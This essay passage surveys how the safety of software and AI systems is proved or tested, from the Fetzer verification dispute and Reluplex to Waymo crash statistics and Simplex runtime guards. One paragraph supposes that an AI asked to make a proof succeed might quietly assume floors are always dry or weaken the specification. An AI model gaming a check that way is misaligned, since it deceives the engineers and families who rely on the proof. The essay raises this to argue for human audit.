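In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, ten researchers objected to the first premise. They wrote that Fetzer had attacked a "straw man", since researchers in the field did not promise certainty about hardware, and called his article irresponsible and dangerous. Fetzer replied by citing Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

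The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute for American mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989). He too quoted Hoare's sentence, and a reader complained that he had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words didn't settle the matter, because Hoare's claim can be true if "environment" means a mathematical description of the computer's surroundings, but Fetzer is right if it means the actual surroundings.

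Other critics attacked the conclusion Fetzer seemed to draw from the third premise. William Bevier and two colleagues argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is very small, and that anyone who thinks it fatal to verification must also give up on physics. They described verification as a way to make highly accurate predictions, as astronomers do. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal had invited to put the dispute in perspective, thought that verifiers had oversold their work. In their view, a proof rules out only certain kinds of error, and nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly.

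Fetzer's critics conceded that verification could not give certainty about the physical machine, which was most of what he wanted from them, but they denied that this made it less useful. Fetzer denied having called it useless. He objected only to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance.

Thirty years later, Peter Ladkin was still arguing against the claim of impossibility. In *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, he pointed out that it is trivial to prove that a running program meets a specification that can't be false. For example, anyone can prove that a robot either moves or doesn't move. This refutes the claim as Ladkin states it, that program verification is impossible, but the family learns nothing about the robot from such a proof.

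Barwise thought the dispute had focused on the easier half of the problem. Engineers design computers to behave like their mathematical models, so the models are usually good. A computer's surroundings and users are much harder to model, and many "bugs" occur because nobody anticipated a situation in which people would use the program.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested writing two specifications. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, gives the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. The first specification covers what the program does with its inputs, and might require that it never clear an aircraft to land until it has received a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this requirement is a purely mathematical question. The second specification requires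 that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, and whether any aircraft aren't using the system. With a mathematical theory of all these, an engineer could prove that a program that meets the first specification will also meet the second, and the proof would be as reliable as the theory.

### A robot that stops in time

The household robot's maker might want to prove that the robot always stops before it reaches a person. Suppose the robot moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react once its camera reports somebody, and then slows down at a constant rate *a*. While it reacts, it travels *vt*. Braking takes a time of *v/a*, during which its average speed is *v*/2, so it travels another *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is therefore

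*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.2 metres while reacting and 0.25 metres while braking, so it needs 0.45 metres to stop. If it starts to react when a person is half a metre away, it stops 5 centimetres from them. An engineer can prove that the gap is at least 5 centimetres for every speed up to 1 metre per second, since a slower robot needs less room to stop.

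If somebody spills a glass of water on the floor, the wheels can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared. The braking distance rises to 1/1.6 = 0.625 metres, and the total stopping distance to about 0.83 metres. The robot has only 0.3 metres left when its brakes start to work, so it hits the person at √(1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.72 metres per second. If the camera misses the person, perhaps because she is sitting on the floor behind a chair, the robot doesn't brake.

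| Situation | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, person detected | 0.45 m | Stops 5 cm short |
| Wet floor, person detected | 0.83 m | Hits her at 0.72 m/s |
| Dry floor, person missed | Never brakes | Hits her at 1 m/s |

The engineer proved that the robot stops in time if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more and the camera reports the person at half a metre. On a wet floor, or when the person is hidden, one of these conditions is false, so the theorem doesn't apply even though the proof is correct.

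The two failures need different remedies. The engineer can allow for wet floors by assuming the worst grip she expects and lowering the top speed. At 0.7 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.45 metres to stop, even on the wet floor. But lowering the speed doesn't keep the camera from missing a person. For that failure, the engineer would need to add another sensor or make the robot so slow and soft that a collision does no harm.

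The proof also assumes that the person stands still. If a child runs towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the gap closes at 2.5 metres per second. They cover the half metre in 0.2 seconds and collide just as the robot begins to brake.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* allows for other people's movements by claiming only that the car will not *cause* an accident. This claim relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, and holds if the car follows the rules and its sensors are right. Another driver may still crash into it. After publication, the essay's author added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump into the road, lightning and meteors. Not causing accidents is a reasonable standard among drivers, who have passed a test and can be held to the law. It is much less suitable for a home, because a two-year-old can't be expected to follow rules and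 her parents care whether she is hurt, whoever is to blame.

### What people have proved about neural networks

The proof about stopping considers only whether the camera reports a person, not the neural network that produces the report. Engineers can prove some things about neural networks too. The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its advice originally came from a table of about two gigabytes, too large for the computers on many aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft and the one it might hit, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "turn hard right".

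In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced a method called Reluplex and used it to prove properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units that pass on positive numbers and output zero otherwise. Once the units that output zero are known, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication by fixed weights and addition, which is easy to analyse.

A network with one such unit shows how a few cases can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose it sets the speed of a robot's arm, in metres per second, from the distance *x* to the nearest person, in metres:

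speed = 0.5*x* − 0.5 × max(0, *x* − 1)

If *x* is at most 1, the unit outputs zero and the speed is 0.5*x*, which is at most 0.5. If *x* is greater than 1, the speed is 0.5*x* − 0.5*x* + 0.5, which equals 0.5. The arm's commanded speed therefore never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, whatever the distance.

With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by considering a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a hard right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within exact numerical limits for "near" and "from the left". Some of their other checks ran out of time, and some found inputs for which a network violated the required property.

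Later tools can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but the properties they prove are usually modest. A typical one is that no slight change to the pixels of a particular picture will change the network's answer. The household robot's network is far larger, and an engineer can't even state the property that matters most to the family. "The other aircraft is near" is a condition on one of ACAS Xu's five numbers, but nobody can write down an equally exact condition on the pixels for "there is a child in this picture". Even for ACAS Xu, the proof covers only what the network does with the five numbers it receives. If the aircraft's sensors get them wrong, the network's advice may suit those numbers but not the real situation.

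### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to bring the surroundings into the proof. Its 17 authors include Barrett and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. For the robot, this would include the formula for stopping, the range of possible grip, the camera's failure rate and the speed at which children run.
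- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that the robot may hit somebody at more than 0.1 metres per second at most once in a million days.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% per decade failed once engineers had a better theory. De Millo and colleagues had used bridges to argue against requiring proofs, since nobody can deduce logically that a bridge will stand, and engineers who had to prove their bridges perfect first would never build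 any. Both points can hold because theory made bridges much safer without making them certain to stand, but the forces on a bridge are easier to model than the behavior of a family at dinner.

The guarantee can be a proof that the robot never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Suppose the camera misses one in 10,000 of the people the robot approaches, and the robot approaches people 50 times a day. The camera will miss someone about every 200 days. If the maker adds a second sensor with the same failure rate, and the two fail independently, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million approaches, or about once in 5,500 years. But if the second sensor misses 1% of the people the camera misses, because a chair hides them from both, this will happen about once in 55 years. The verifier's arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the guarantee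 depends on whether someone has measured how often the sensors fail together.

The proposal's most demanding condition is that the world model cover *all* potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. Smith had argued that every model must leave things out. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by making the model deliberately too pessimistic. A model that allows any grip from 0.8 to 2 metres per second squared doesn't need to mention water, spilt rice or polish, because that range covers the effects of all three. The designers of a missile-warning system could have assumed that a radar echo might come from anything at all. They could not then have proved that an echo meant an attack, which would have been the right result. But if the model allows the camera to miss anybody at any moment, the only robot that can be proved safe may be one that hardly moves. Pessimism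 also doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has represented in any form, such as the curtain above the candle.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* reports that critics doubt proofs are feasible for physical systems embedded in "messy human systems". It replies that nobody has to prove Newton's laws correct, only that a car will not crash in a given situation if those laws hold. The essay argues that engineers can combine such proofs with measured failure rates for the sensors, as they do for other hardware. It does not claim that this would solve AI safety in general, and it concedes that the approach would not stop a far more intelligent machine from finding an overlooked case or exploiting physics that people don't yet know.

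### The British programme

David Dalrymple, the first-named of the 17, also became director of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the programme's aims. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", which uses advanced AI to check other AI systems before and during their use. AI models would help human experts write the world model and the specification. Other models would search for a proof that a given system meets the specification under that world model, and a separate, formally verified program would check the proof.

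Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections he expected: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a system with a proof could not compete with a system without one, and that nobody would use it even if it could compete. To answer them, he planned first a language in which experts who are not mathematicians can write models, then a controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation, and then a system in actual use. His candidates for early demonstrations included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

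Systems such as electricity grids are sensible places to start. A grid has known components, its operators already use mathematical models of it, and they can state many of its limits in numbers. For the same reasons, success there would be weak evidence that a robot in a home could be proved safe, because most of the difficulty there lies in writing the model.

The first version of Dalrymple's plan required the AI to produce a firm upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple later revised the plan to also accept estimates that would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. Such an estimate can still be too low when someone stops the computer and reads the result, so it matters which kind of "guarantee" a system has.

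### When proofs become cheap

In 1979 De Millo and his co-authors could find no verification of a working system. In 1985, by Smith's account, the state of the art in verification was a program of several hundred lines, while the missile defence system the United States was planning would need at least ten million. The labour of verification was a serious obstacle, and Dalrymple's programme depends on AI to remove it.

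If AI can write proofs with little effort, the complaint that nobody will read them is much weaker, because a computer can check even a 20,000-line proof. People then have to trust the checking program, but McCarthy pointed out that this is a single program, so it is worth a great deal of human effort to get it right. A manufacturer could also have AI write a new proof for each software update, which answers the objection that real programs change too often.

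Using AI to write proofs reduces the work of getting from the assumptions to the conclusion, but not the work of checking the assumptions. An AI could prove in an afternoon that the robot stops in time on a thousand different surfaces, each with its own value for the grip, and the family would still not know which value applies to their kitchen floor.

AI-written proofs may even make bad assumptions more common. De Millo and colleagues warned that a proof is worth something only if the program and its specification come from independent sources. If a developer asks an AI to make a proof succeed, the AI might improve the robot, but it might instead add the assumption that floors are always dry, or weaken the specification until it resembles Ladkin's trivial one. The checker would accept all three proofs. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the world models, and wants the AI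 to write them in a language those people can understand. Such an audit is the kind of slow human work that AI-written proofs were supposed to save, although a list of assumptions is much shorter than a proof.

When proofs are easy to produce, they can also help an engineer plan her measurements, because she can look for the weakest assumption under which the robot still stops in time. At 1 metre per second, with half a metre to spare and 0.2 metres lost to the reaction, the robot has to brake within 0.3 metres, which requires a deceleration of at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7 metres per second squared. She then only needs to find out which floors fall below 1.7, not the exact value for every floor. To do that, she has to test the brakes on wet tiles in some real kitchens.

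## How much testing would be needed

Suppose the engineer runs 300 stopping tests on wet kitchen tiles, and the robot stops in time in all of them. She can't conclude that it always will, but she can calculate how often it might still fail. The same calculation gives the time an aircraft, a self-driving car or a household robot would have to work without an accident before its record alone could show it is safe enough.

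### From failure-free hours to a failure rate

Let *p* be the chance that a machine fails in any one hour. Assume that *p* never changes and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The machine then runs for one hour without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and for *n* hours with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ.

The engineer wants a test so long that a machine with failure rate *p* would probably not survive it. Let α be the largest chance she will accept that such a machine survives by luck. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to α and solving for *n* gives

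*n* = −ln(α)/*p*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. A record of *n* failure-free hours therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. The formula also works for stops, so 300 good stops support a failure rate below 1 in 100. The 95% confidence means that a robot with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher would have at most a 5% chance of making all 300 stops without a failure. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 100.

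For civil aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, *n* is about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If the machine fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 billion hours in total to support the same claim.

### One failure in a billion hours

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could test software to this standard. Software has a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out, because the inputs from its surroundings are unpredictable and a hidden mistake causes a failure whenever an input reaches it. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running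 at the same time.

Developers may not save enough time by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

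Testing faster than real time is useful for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves little time. Testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

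Another plan was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, two would hardly ever fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. They could discover this only because the versions failed fairly often. For very reliable programs, it would take centuries of testing to learn whether the versions fail together.

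In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a failure-free record lets us infer about future failures. They imagined a tester who at first regards every possible failure rate as equally likely, and then sees *s* hours without a failure.

1. By Bayes's theorem, the test leaves each failure rate *p* with a weight of *s*e⁻ᵖˢ, so high rates become much less plausible than low ones.
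2. A machine with failure rate *p* survives another *t* hours with probability e⁻ᵖᵗ.
3. Averaging this over all the rates, with their weights, gives a probability of *s*/(*s* + *t*).

When *t* equals *s*, the result is one half. So a robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without hurting anyone has an even chance of working another 1,000 hours safely, and a one in ten chance of working another 9,000. Testers would have to observe a billion safe hours before the robot had an even chance of completing a billion more.

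The result depends on the tester starting out ignorant, in the sense that she considers a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as likely as one between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this was unrealistic, so they also considered a tester with a definite opinion. She wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In their example, she must believe before the test that the chance is about 46%. The test raises it only to 50%, so nearly all her confidence comes from what she believed beforehand.

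### Miles without a driver

A machine doesn't always need such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. Human drivers also fall short of the standard for airliners. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death every 3.7 million hours, about 270 times aviation's target rate.

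In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to match or beat human drivers, with 95% confidence:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
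| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than people's, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. A larger safety improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below human drivers', about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that the cars were safer.

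One company has now driven almost 275 million miles. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of people driving on similar streets in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
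|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but they had about three. The mileage is enough to support claims about injuries in general, and about serious injuries and deaths combined. It is also enough to show large reductions in injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It isn't enough for some rarer kinds of crash. For example, Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 13, and the difference could be due to chance.

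The mileage also can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, as Waymo acknowledges. *Data*, an Arizona news report based partly on federal crash records, describes one death between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. If this were the only death in 271.3 million miles, the record would support a rate below about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rate could still be higher than that of human drivers. Leaving the death out because the Waymo car was not to blame would lower the figure to about 1.1, but the comparison would be unfair because the human rate includes every death, regardless of blame.

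### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's own researchers produced these figures, although their methods have been peer reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two journal papers by Kusano and colleagues. The first, from 2024, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the second paper also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

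An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make a similar correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, gives a similar result for injuries. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. In Austin, the rate of such crashes was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample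 was small.

The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers too, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Its cars may be much safer than the average driver and only a little safer than a careful one.

### New roads and shared mistakes

The formula assumes that future hours will be like those in the test. Waymo's figures cover ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow, so they provide very little evidence about safety on icy roads or freeways. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a failure rate in one environment from the rate measured in another.

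A car can also leave the environment its maker tested it in. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a case from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near San Francisco. The car, which was not qualified for freeways, stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Driving on ordinary streets would have given Waymo little warning of this accident, because a car that stops there is usually much less dangerous. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

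The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but the cars in a fleet may share software and therefore its mistakes. Suppose an update makes cars misread a certain roadworks sign, and 20 of them crash in one night. The crashes have a single cause, so the formula should be applied to updates rather than miles. If a company has released 30 updates without such a mistake, the formula supports only the claim that fewer than one update in ten contains one, even if the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

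The safety record of human drivers also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles driven in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A self-driving car that only matched the 1994 rate would have looked dangerous by 2013.

### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It says that dividing them by version would leave too few miles in each group to compare, and that researchers who study other safety technology also pool their data. Pooling is a fair way to find out whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but the combined data are weaker evidence about the next version.

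Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. To be confident that the repaired program is even as good as the old one, a tester has to watch it run for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They cite evidence that, in some large systems, a repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

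How long a single version of the software must be tested depends on the kind of accident. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total in its four largest markets as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. Six months later the total was 262.7 million, an increase of about 15 million miles a month. At that pace, Waymo could show in about a month that one version causes serious injuries no more often than human drivers do, provided that none occurred. To show the same for deaths, it would have to leave the software unchanged for about a year and a half, without making repairs that might prevent some of those deaths.

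Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence of safety after it. Almost all the evidence about braking still applies if a company changes only the screen on which passengers choose music, but the old miles count for much less if it retrains the neural network that recognises pedestrians.

### Simulation and earlier experience

A company can test a new version in simulation before putting it on the road. If 100,000 simulations each run ten times faster than real time, they cover three billion hours in 125 days, so the number of hours is no longer an obstacle. Engineers can also rerun the same dangerous situations after every update.

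The result depends on how accurately the simulator represents real driving. Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for a doubtful assumption by cautiously supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Suppose the simulations show less than one failure in a billion hours, but one real hour in 100,000 contains something that the simulator can't represent. The cautious estimate is then about one failure in 100,000 hours, and more simulation won't improve it. The engineers would have to improve the simulator, or find out on real roads how the car copes with what the simulator leaves out.

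Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its car in place of one of the drivers. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which Waymo's real-world miles can't yet provide. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't show how often the car would cause a fatal crash that a person would not, for example by stopping on a freeway.

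Earlier successes also give some confidence in a new system. Suppose a team has used the same method to build eight systems, all of which proved extremely reliable. If a tester starts with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the ninth system a 9/10 chance of being as good. For a flight controller, a one in ten chance of not being good enough is still far too high. They found that combining a good record with a long test increases confidence only modestly.

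Regulators have responded by judging software partly on other grounds. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidelines that set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. The guidelines call for good development practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Waymo likewise bases its decision to release a new version on a safety case, then checks that decision against the crash record.

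### Robots in homes and factories

Even for cars, the necessary records are incomplete. American regulators require companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars have driven. The IIHS counted 50 crashes involving cars from the robotaxi company Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either because only Waymo had supplied its mileage.

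The hours that household robots work, and the injuries they cause, are less well recorded than the miles and crashes of robotaxis. If families would accept one serious injury per 10,000 years of robot use, a manufacturer would have to run 30,000 robots for a year without a serious injury to show, at 95% confidence, that its robots meet that standard. A year-long trial in 100 homes with no serious injuries would show only that the rate is below one per 33 years. If families report only half the injuries, the manufacturer would need 60,000 robots to run for a year with no reported serious injuries.

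Homes also vary more than the streets of one city do. Watching a robot work for years in a flat with level floors and no children would reveal little about how it would behave near a staircase with a two-year-old at the top. There is no obvious human standard to compare it with either, because nobody counts how often people hurt a child while clearing the table.

A factory can record a robot's hours automatically, and its robots may repeat the same movements all day, so one hour is much like the next. But an hour is evidence about injuries only if somebody is within the robot's reach. If people are within reach 1% of the time, a million hours of work include only 10,000 useful ones. Past hours also become weaker evidence when the robot gets a new task or a software update.

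A manufacturer can reduce testing by relying on a simpler part for protection. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidance against assuming that a nuclear plant's safety software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, so the plant's designers can't depend on it alone. By the same formula, it takes about 30,000 successful trials to support a failure rate of one in 10,000. If the part is a bumper that cuts the robot's motor on contact, a machine that presses it every three seconds can complete those trials in 25 hours. The presses must resemble real collisions, including gentle ones and ones at the corners.

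## Guarding an AI component that cannot itself be verified

A manufacturer can test a bumper in a day, but it can't prove that the neural network controlling the robot's arm is safe, or test the network for long enough to be confident. Engineers instead leave the network unverified, add a simpler part that limits what the network can do, and verify that part. A runtime monitor, or guard, is a component that checks a system while it runs and steps in before the system breaks a limit. Using a guard partly answers Rodd's doubts about certifying AI for hazardous equipment, because a certifier can concentrate on the guard.

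### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, to let factories try new software without having to trust it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve its product. The improvement needed only a small software change, but the line manager refused to install it. The technician who wrote the software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

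In 2001 Sha turned this into a general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the principle as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. The list must be sorted correctly, and preferably quickly. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast program first, inside a verified module that lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. The module then checks the order in one pass through the list. If the fast program has made a mistake or taken too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is therefore always correct,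 whatever is wrong with the fast program.

This works because checking a list is much easier than sorting one. A robot rarely has such a convenient check, because nobody can say exactly which movement is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check whether the machine could still recover after carrying out a command. If the command might put the machine beyond recovery, the system rejects it, and otherwise gives it the benefit of the doubt. A Simplex system therefore has three parts:

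1. A complex controller does the job in normal conditions. It may contain a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
2. A fallback controller does the job less well, but is simple enough for engineers to verify that it keeps the machine safe.
3. A decision module, which engineers also verify, monitors the machine and hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still recover.

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary software uses control rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older rules can handle.

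Sha preferred a simple fallback to several complicated programs that vote. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the 2001 paper, gives the formula behind this choice, in which a program's reliability falls with its complexity and rises with the effort its developers put in. Suppose a program that gets all of a team's effort has a 90% chance of completing a mission. If the team splits that effort equally among three such programs, each has a 72.9% chance. Even if they fail independently, the chance that at least two work is only 82%. But a fallback with a tenth of the complexity and a third of the effort has a 97% chance. The formula is just a simple one that fits Sha's assumptions, so these figures illustrate his argument and don't measure real software.

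### Switching while the robot can still stop

Sha and colleagues divide a machine's states into operational states, mishap states (in which it does damage or injures someone) and hazardous states, which are neither. A decision module has to switch to the fallback at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine out of a mishap state. Switching when the machine is about to enter a mishap state is too late, just as a driver can't avoid a wall by braking right in front of it.

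An engineer can calculate this edge by hand for the household robot's wheels. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, and the decision module measures the distance to the nearest person ten times a second. The neural network can accelerate the robot by at most 1 metre per second squared, and the fallback brakes at 2 metres per second squared with no further delay. Because the decision module can't predict what the network will do, it has to allow for full acceleration towards the person.

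1. If the network accelerates until the next check, the robot travels 0.105 metres and reaches 1.1 metres per second.
2. Braking from that speed takes another 1.1²/(2 × 2) = 0.3025 metres.
3. The robot therefore needs about 0.41 metres.

If the person is farther away than that, the network keeps control until the next check. Otherwise the fallback brakes. The distance increases if the fallback has to allow for a wet floor, where the robot brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared, or for a child who may run towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second:

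| What the fallback allows for | Distance at which it takes over |
|---|---|
| Dry floor, person standing still | 0.41 m |
| Wet floor, person standing still | 0.86 m |
| Dry floor, running child | 1.38 m |
| Wet floor, running child | 3.07 m |

A robot that always allowed for a running child on a wet floor would hardly move in a small dining room with a child in it. The designer might have the robot slow to 0.3 metres per second whenever a child is in the room, since at that speed the same cautious fallback would take over only at about 1 metre from the child. Even then, the robot is guaranteed only to have stopped before it touches the child, who can still run into it.

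Engineers need more mathematics for machines with more moving parts. Foo explains that they can use a Lyapunov function, like the one Perkins and Barto used to keep their pendulum on course, to find a region that the fallback will never leave once it takes control. Yang, Islam and colleagues find such a region with barrier certificates, a related kind of proof. Their decision module then samples the machine's state at each time step.

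None of these calculations involves the network's weights, so the manufacturer can retrain the network without invalidating the proof about the guard, as long as the new network can't interfere with the guard. According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have allowed for. They can ensure that the simple part runs in time by giving it priority on the processor, so that a network stuck in a long calculation can't delay the brakes.

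In an early demonstration, Sha and his colleagues invited audience members to put bugs into software that was balancing an upright pendulum. They reported that the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse. This is good evidence that the design tolerates bad software, but weaker evidence that it would work in a home, because a pendulum on a laboratory bench has only a few measurable states and no small children running around it.

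Aircraft engineers needed similar monitors for controllers that learn in flight. In the early 2000s NASA experimented with neural networks that adjusted an aircraft's controls to help pilots fly it if it was damaged. Researchers developed ways to check the networks as they adapted. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, cite a 2006 study by Cukic and colleagues on assessing neural-network controllers while they run as an early example of monitoring. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), autonomous systems now often use the Simplex design, sometimes with a learned main controller.

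### A set of states that the machine never leaves

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton state the condition that such a guard should meet, using a car's emergency braking system as their example. Let *S* be the set of states known to be safe, which they call the safety envelope, and let EB(*S*) be all the states the car can reach when the braking system EB acts from a state in *S*. The condition is

EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*

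In words, every action from a safe state leads to a safe state. If the car starts in *S*, it is still in *S* after every action for as long as it drives, so an engineer only has to prove the rule for a single action rather than predict the whole journey.

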